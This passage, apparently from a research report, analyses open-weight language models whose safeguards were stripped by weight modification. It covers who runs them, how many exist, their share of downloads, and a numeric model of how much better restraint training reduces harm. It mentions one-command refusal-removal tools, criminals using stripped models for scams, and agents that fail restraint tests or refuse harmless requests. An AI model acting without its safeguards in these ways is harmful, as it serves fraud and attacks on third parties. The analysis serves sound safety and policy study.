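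A skilled adversary modifies the weights personally, which has cost from a few dollars for small models to a few thousand for GLM-5.3. Here too, a pass on the restraint test provides almost no assurance. The adversary may do more damage by sharing the modified model than by using it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but considered offering stripped models to everyone a different matter.

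The people who build harnesses are often not the people who modify weights. Garcia and colleagues describe hacking and malware tools whose makers took a ready-made modified model and added prompts, tools and an interface, without modifying the model further. Because a harness builder can use weights that someone else modified, the value of a pass depends on which weights are running.

| Who | Weights in use | What a hostile-harness pass is worth |
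|---|---|---|
| Careless deployer with an endless loop | Unmodified, often compressed | A great deal, if the tests resemble the real harness and last as long |
| Ambitious deployer who doesn't want a modified model | Unmodified | A fair amount, if the developer searched harder than the deployer will |
| Customer of a company hosting an open model | Whatever the company runs | As much as for a closed model, or almost nothing if the company has modified the weights |
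| Outsider who plants instructions | The victim's | A good deal, if the victim runs the original and the tests included such attacks |
| Unskilled adversary with a ready-made model | Modified by someone else | Almost nothing |
| Skilled adversary | Modified by the adversary | Almost nothing |

### How many modified models there are

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on the largest public hosting site carried labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, Stokel-Walker reported in November. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted more than 6,000 models modified by directional ablation, up from about 600 in 2024.

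These totals include many copies of the same model. Garcia and colleagues at the company 10a Labs sorted 12,360 entries published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 were original modified models, and 8,164 were compressed copies of them. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61 per cent of these accounts published just one. The researchers used a language model to do the sorting and did not check its accuracy against human judgement, so the exact figures are uncertain.

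The copies make removal from a hosting site less effective. Other people had made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 originals, and those copies would remain available if the originals were taken down. Hosting sites also have to decide what to remove. In October, the site in Stokel-Walker's report removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had marketed it for offensive cyber work, but left up others with similar descriptions.

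Production of modified models rose sharply after a new tool in November 2025 let people remove refusal with a single command. Garcia and colleagues counted about 89 new originals a month over the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. New applications built on modified models also rose, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, but that increase began several months before the new tool, when ready-made copies became easier to install. How easy modified models are to run seems to affect their use more than how many are available.

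Garcia and colleagues identified 1,643 of these applications. Of these, 25 per cent were malicious by design, and the rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37 per cent of the total. Michigan Public cites legitimate uses such as cybersecurity research and law enforcement exercises that simulate terrorist attacks. It also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research how much explosive would destroy a particular building. These anecdotes don't show how common either kind of use is.

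### How much use is unmodified

Nobody has measured the share of use that involves modified weights. People run these models on their own computers, where the developers can't see what they do.

Downloads give a rough indication. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 modified-model repositories up to September 2025. One popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million by itself. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 mainstream open models and found more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. If the two groups don't overlap, modified models account for roughly

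43.1 / (3,000 + 43.1) ≈ 1.4 per cent

of the combined downloads.

This estimate could be too low or too high. The count of modified models stops six months earlier, and download figures were missing for 837 of the repositories, both of which lower the share. Sokhansanj also searched for terms such as "roleplay", which may have raised it by including models that still had their safeguards. Download counts also don't show how many people use the models, since one person may download the same file every time they start a rented machine, while another downloads it once and runs it for a year.

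Hosted use probably raises the unmodified share, because a company can serve thousands of customers from one download, and hardly any of the hosted models available in October 2025 were modified. SentinelLABS's scan of self-hosted servers found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families, but a modified Llama belongs to the same family as the original, so this doesn't show how many models were modified. The great majority of use is probably unmodified, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish a modified share of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

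### How much harm better training could prevent

An example with invented numbers shows what follows from a small modified share. Suppose 1,000 deployers run the earning agent, 950 with unmodified weights and 50 with modified ones. Better training, which the developer has checked with hostile harnesses, cuts the failure rate of unmodified agents from 20 to 5 per cent. The modified agents always fail. If f is the failure rate of the unmodified agents and k is the harm from one modified failure, relative to the harm from an unmodified one, then

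total harm = 950f + 50k

If every failure does equal harm, k is 1, and the total falls from 240 (950 × 0.20 + 50) to 97.5 (950 × 0.05 + 50), a reduction of 59 per cent. The table compares this case with two others.

| Assumption | Harm before | Harm after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure does equal harm | 240 | 97.5 | 59% |
| Each modified failure does 100 times the harm | 5,190 | 5,047.5 | 2.7% |
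| Equal harm, but half of those whom the training stops switch to a modified model | 240 | 168.75 | 30% |

The 59 per cent reduction with equal harm depends only modestly on the assumptions that 5 per cent of deployers run modified weights and that modified agents always fail. If the share were 1.4 per cent, as the download figures suggest, the reduction would be 70 per cent. If instead modified agents failed 80 per cent of the time, it would be 62 per cent.

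The assumption about severity matters far more. The training prevents 142.5 failures in both of the first two cases, but in the second they are a small part of a larger total. Even if only 1.4 per cent of deployers ran modified weights, the reduction would be 9 per cent if each failure by a modified model did 100 times as much harm as one by an unmodified model. The factor of 100 is a guess, and the right figure depends on the danger. A modified agent that overspends may do no more damage than an unmodified one, but one that helps somebody attack a hospital could do far more than 100 times as much. A developer therefore can't conclude that modified models are a small part of the problem because few deployers use them.

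The third case drops the assumption that deployers keep the same weights when the agent becomes more restrained. Half of the 142.5 deployers whom the training would have stopped find a modified model and fail anyway, which adds back 71.25 failures.

How many people would switch depends on why their agents were failing. An ambitious deployer or a criminal has a reason to switch, but a careless deployer doesn't, because the better-trained agent now does what they wanted. Gizmodo describes the startup's apparent market as developers annoyed by refusals of harmless requests. Michigan Public reports that a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user directed them to a tool for removing the safeguards. There appears to be no published estimate of how often people switch.

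Switching could even make better training counterproductive. If a share s of the people whom the training stops switch to modified models, and each of them then does k times as much harm as before, the training reduces total harm only when

s × k < 1

If all failures do equal harm, this holds unless everyone switches. If a modified model made each switcher's failure 100 times worse, total harm would rise once more than 1 per cent switched. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for the earning agent, because much of the difference in severity comes from the people involved, and a small business that switches to earn 1,500 dollars doesn't become a fraud ring. If the original 50 do 100 times the harm but the switchers do no more than before, total harm still falls, by 1.4 per cent.

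A developer can discourage switching by making restraint less inconvenient for people with legitimate aims. If the business that owns the agent can raise the limit to 1,500 dollars with an ordinary instruction, it has no reason to look for a copy without a limit.
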